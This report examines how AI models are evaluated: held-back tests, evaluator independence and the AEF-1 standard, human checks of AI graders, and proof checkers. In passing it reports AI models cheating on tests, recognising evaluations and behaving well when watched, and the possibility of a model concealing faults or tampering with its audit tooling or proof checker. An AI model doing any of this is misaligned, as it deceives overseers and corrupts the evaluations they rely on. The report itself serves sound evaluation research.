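A drop in observed faults can therefore be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR took this as a good sign for OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling real improvement from concealment would require deep access to the developer's systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

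Tests that developers hold back until the end solve part of the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn score every submission on two sets of data but show the candidate only one of the scores. Suppose a candidate makes 20 equally good submissions, and chance moves each visible score by about 2 points. The submission with the best visible score will look nearly 4 points better than it is. Its hidden score has no such bias, because nobody used that score to choose it. A held-back test can also expose a model that learned only to pass the original scenarios. If the test catches 80% of the 47 faulty models and developers scrap those, about nine remain.

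A held-back test works only once. If developers adjust the model after it fails and then run the test again, they start selecting versions by their scores on that test too, even if no question leaks. They need a fresh test for each final decision, or at least a published count of how many versions they tried.

A held-back test also can't catch a model that has learned to behave well whenever it notices any test, because such a model doesn't need to have seen the scenarios before. AISI wrote its evaluations separately from Anthropic's, and Opus 4.8 could still tell them from real use. Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, but the candidate's behaviour in actual use is the only evidence that doesn't depend on it mistaking a test for real work.

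## Independent examiners and human checks

An outside examiner can write tests that a developer has never trained against, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did for Claude Opus 4.8. But it can also reuse the developer's questions, or use the developer's models to run and grade the test. To judge what an outside result adds, readers need to know who ran the test, who designed it, and which models served as examiner and grader.

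### Three kinds of independence

An organisation is independent of a developer if the developer doesn't own it, control it or reward it for particular findings. Independence gives it less reason to hide a bad result, but it may still use the developer's models. METR, for instance, is separate from OpenAI but used an OpenAI model for some of its reading of the Hugging Face transcripts, and that model tended to adopt the viewpoint of OpenAI's agents.

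Artificial Analysis is an independent company, but it based its version of GDPval on tasks that OpenAI published. If those tasks happen to suit OpenAI's models, anyone who uses them will find the same advantage. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem in a programme it launched in July, which tests volunteered models on data that the agency keeps private (NIST, 2026).

Anthropic ran most evaluations of Opus 4.8 in-house, with separate contributions from AISI and Andon Labs. It has released an auditing tool, Petri, so outsiders can run the same kind of automated audit. If an institute ran Petri on Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's scenarios and a Claude judge, and got the same results as Anthropic, that would be good evidence that Anthropic reported its results accurately and that nobody, including Opus 4.8, had altered Anthropic's copy of Petri.

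The rerun would still miss misconduct that the scenarios never provoke or that the judge overlooks. If the judge misses 20 of every 100 bad conversations because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of deception, Anthropic and the institute will both count 80. A judge from another developer might catch some of the 20, and new scenarios might provoke other misconduct. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming a developer's claims and adding "methodological independence" as separate benefits of outside assessment, and the rerun provides only the first.

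An independent body can also depend on developers for its evidence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases its claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The paper calls for the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

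Outside examiners cannot avoid depending on developers for some information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 183 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers can say with authority where the training data came from, so an outside check for contamination has to rely partly on their word.

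### How to check a model's marks

When a model grades an exam, people can independently mark a sample of the answers. Those marks can correct the total score, but only if the examiner collects them carefully.

Ordinary code should randomly select the marks that people will check, and do so only after the grader has finished, so that nobody can take extra care over those marks. If staff choose the answers themselves, they will tend to pick ones that look odd and overestimate the error rate.

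The human markers shouldn't know who wrote an answer or what mark the model gave it. Suppose the model marks 5% of answers wrongly, and a marker who sees its marks misses two in five of those mistakes. The measured error rate will then be 3%.

Human markers also make mistakes. If a model misjudges 5% of answers and a human marker misjudges 4%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.6% of answers. A researcher who treats every disagreement as the model's mistake will report an error rate of 8.6% instead of 5%.

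With two markers working separately and a third who settles their disagreements, the human verdict is wrong on about 0.5% of answers. Both markers are wrong on 0.16%, and the third settles a disagreement wrongly on another 0.31%. The measured error rate falls to 5.4%. These figures assume that the markers' mistakes are unrelated, but an ambiguous marking guide can mislead all three. The examiner should therefore publish how often the first two markers disagreed.

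The required sample depends mainly on the error rate and the precision wanted. For an error rate p and n checked answers, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a check of 400 marks finds 20 wrong, the examiner can report an error rate of 5%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2 percentage points. This gives an interval from about 3% to 7%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 1,800 checks. The number of checks needed hardly depends on whether the model marked 10,000 answers or a million.

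The formula assumes that the 400 answers are independent. If they come from 100 questions with four answers each, one flaw in a marking guide can cause several errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same question, 400 answers give only as much information as 400/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 210, independent answers, and the margin grows to 3 points. The examiner should spread the sample over as many questions as possible.

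The cost of human marking depends on the work being marked. Two markers, each paid $47 an hour and spending five minutes per answer, would cost about $3,100 for 400 short answers. At GDPval's $86 per review, the 800 reviews needed to mark 400 answers twice would cost almost $69,000.

### Rare but serious errors

A sample that estimates the average error rate well can easily miss a rare, dangerous mistake. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 medical answers and accepts ten that recommend a tenfold overdose. A random sample of 400 has only about a one in three chance of containing any of the ten. If people find no such error in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% (roughly 3/400), or 75 overdoses in the 10,000 answers.

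The examiner therefore needs a targeted sample as well. Suppose software picks out 500 answers that recommend a dose. People who check all 500 will find every overdose among them, perhaps eight of the ten. The software missed the other two, possibly because those answers spell out the number or describe the dose in tablets.

To learn about those, people still have to check a random sample of the remaining 9,500 answers. If they find one overdose in 400, it stands for about 24 (9,500/400), and the estimated total is 8 + 24, or 32. Combining the two samples and reporting nine overdoses in 900 answers as a rate of 1% would be wrong, because people checked a much larger share of the answers where they expected trouble. They use the targeted sample to find errors to correct and the random one to estimate how many remain.

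### Researchers as examiners of their own question

Finding qualified markers is harder for a long piece of research. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same set of that year's papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, because each then accepts one paper in eight that the other rejects, which is half of its acceptances.

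For better-informed examiners, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, turned to researchers who had already worked on the same questions. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written the submission to grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it has seen before.

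The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 with web access, a computer, graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 of credit for running the model. It had six days for each paper, including a one-day extension. The researchers asked it to rewrite its drafts because they were so hard to read.

The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Its early ideas resembled the authors' own, but it dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings and concluded that none could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original submission, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

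Examiners who have spent months on a question know which approaches fail and why, so they can tell a failed approach from one the agent abandoned too soon. The agent also can't look up their findings, which are unpublished. This kind of examination also prevents a developer from submitting 50 papers to a conference and reporting only the one accepted, as it could with ordinary blind review.

The experiment also compared human and AI reviewers. The agent had several AI tools review its drafts. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the authors' objections, but it listed them among minor objections and mostly gave a "weak reject". Another tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that recommendation too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stricter tools recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, since neither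 paper was good.

The human grades have the same limitation. The two authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them, had their own preferred methods, and were co-authors of the study. One member of the core research team had co-written one of the unpublished submissions. A fairer test would mix AI papers with human attempts at the same question and hide which was which. Kirgis and colleagues did release the reviews and much of the agent's work so that others can judge, and both graders gave specific reasons.

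The study is much better evidence of how these agents fail than of how often, because it covers only two questions and the agents failed on both. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions would still fail two out of two a quarter of the time. With two failures in two attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. A rerun of the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the failures weren't peculiar to one model or its software, but the rerun added no new question.

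### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Kirgis and colleagues disclosed their own biases, including that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to make such disclosure routine. In December 2025 it published AEF-1. Transluce, a nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for outside evaluations.

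AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators must state on the checklist whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and disclose any shares that a competitor holds in them.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its systems. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions.

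- Frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them and don't pay for particular findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods and findings, and the company can ask only for limited, temporary redactions.
- The company can't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing or cutting off funding.
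- Evaluators get the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work inside the company.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questioned whether the Forum's members are independent. He argued that most of them belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI, and that people move between these organisations and AI companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1.

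On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) raised five objections to the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses a job that an evaluator left last month or hopes to get next month. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shares but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. It can't stop a company from using future access as leverage, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

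Bak-Coleman gives examples of these gaps in practice. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. He also mentions Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't prohibit the arrangement.

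These cases show that the rules are weak, but they don't show that the findings were distorted. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, which went further than the checklist required. The gap on employment could easily be closed by asking about jobs held in the past few years and any pending offers.

The Forum's letter says that frontier AI companies, not just the one under evaluation, shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator, which answers part of the objection about competitors. A minority stake like Anthropic's would still be allowed. The objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has a reason to soften its criticism in this one, and disclosing the dependence doesn't remove that reason.

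All five objections concern people and money. An evaluator could meet every one of them and still have a Claude model judge Claude.

### Pledges and laws on outside assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unclear in early October who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

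At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another, AB 1405, that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that he also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on the laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

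In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator can demand access for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes a draft rule that specifies what this access includes.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | The company | Still open in early October 2026 |
| White House accord | The company | No level in the reported pledge |
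| California's two laws | The company, by contract | Experts to advise on embedding |
| Draft EU rule | The European Commission | Model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever access the developer's employees have |

In three of the four arrangements, the company chooses its own assessor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that an assessor's income wouldn't depend on one client. It suggests the Frontier Model Forum as the initial host. But the companies formed that body, so the fund would need rules to stop them from jointly favouring lenient assessors.

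Access matters most for questions that outsiders can't answer by talking to the model. With access to the weights, for example, an assessor could repeat Anthropic's experiment in suppressing a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. But more access doesn't guarantee a useful assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

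As reported, none of these pledges or laws requires assessors to disclose which AI models they used. In its letter, the Forum asks evaluators to be open about their methods, which should include their use of AI, but none of the five conditions mentions it. METR volunteered this information about its Hugging Face investigation. Otherwise, readers would have had no reason to suspect the agents' influence.

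*AI LLM policy*, which sets rules for people who review research papers, could serve as a template for AI assessments. Reviewers must report how they used AI tools, ideally with links to the conversations, and identify any text that a model wrote. They must also do at least eight hours of work themselves, check any points the AI raised, and stand by the whole review. Disclosures in AI assessments should also name each model's developer and version, describe what the model did, and give its error rate on a sample that people checked.

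### When people cannot judge the answers

A human check is useless if the markers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. This can happen when a candidate writes a proof several hundred pages long or proposes a drug that works in a way nobody has studied. Two markers may then agree only because the answer persuaded both of them. Examiners have three partial substitutes for human judgement.

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, however clever the candidate is and even if no person understands the proof. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem. For example, a candidate might "prove" a claim about every number that is greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so any such claim is true, and the program will accept the proof. People can still check the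 statement because reading it and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

The candidate must also be unable to tamper with the proof checker, and examiners can guard against faults in one checker by running the proof through another. Most subjects have no equivalent check; in medicine, for example, no program can prove that a treatment will help the woman on warfarin.

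An examiner can check predictions by waiting to see what happens. If a candidate says that a drug will shrink a tumour, a trial can show whether it does, even if no doctor understands the candidate's reasoning. A model's style can't bias the result. But outcomes arrive late and depend heavily on chance. If one model's treatment plans succeed 75% of the time and another's 70%, a trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the developer may have replaced both models before it ends. Waiting for outcomes is also unacceptable when a wrong answer could cause a disaster.

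An examiner can get results much sooner by asking questions whose answers only the examiner knows. In mathematics, it is often easy to start with the answer and build a question from it. For example, the examiner can use a computer to multiply two large prime numbers, then ask the candidate to find the primes from the product, which can be extremely hard. The examiner already knows the primes and can mark the answer instantly. In other fields, an examiner can hide a fault in a large program and ask the candidate to find it, or use unpublished results, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

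This method is limited to questions that people can construct or have already answered. A fault that a programmer planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The candidate may also guess which questions have known answers and take more care over them. Examiners can reduce this risk by mixing in open questions of the same form.

Questions with known answers can also measure how well a model grades work that people can't judge. Suppose experts plant errors in 200 long proofs, and the grader finds 180 of them. If it also raises few false alarms, it seems reasonable to trust it with other proofs of the same kind, though its 90% detection rate applies only to errors that the experts could invent. A stronger candidate may make subtler mistakes, and a grader trained on much the same material may miss most of them. A proof assistant can determine whether a formal proof is valid.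 In medicine, the examiner would have to compare the grader's marks with what later happens to patients.
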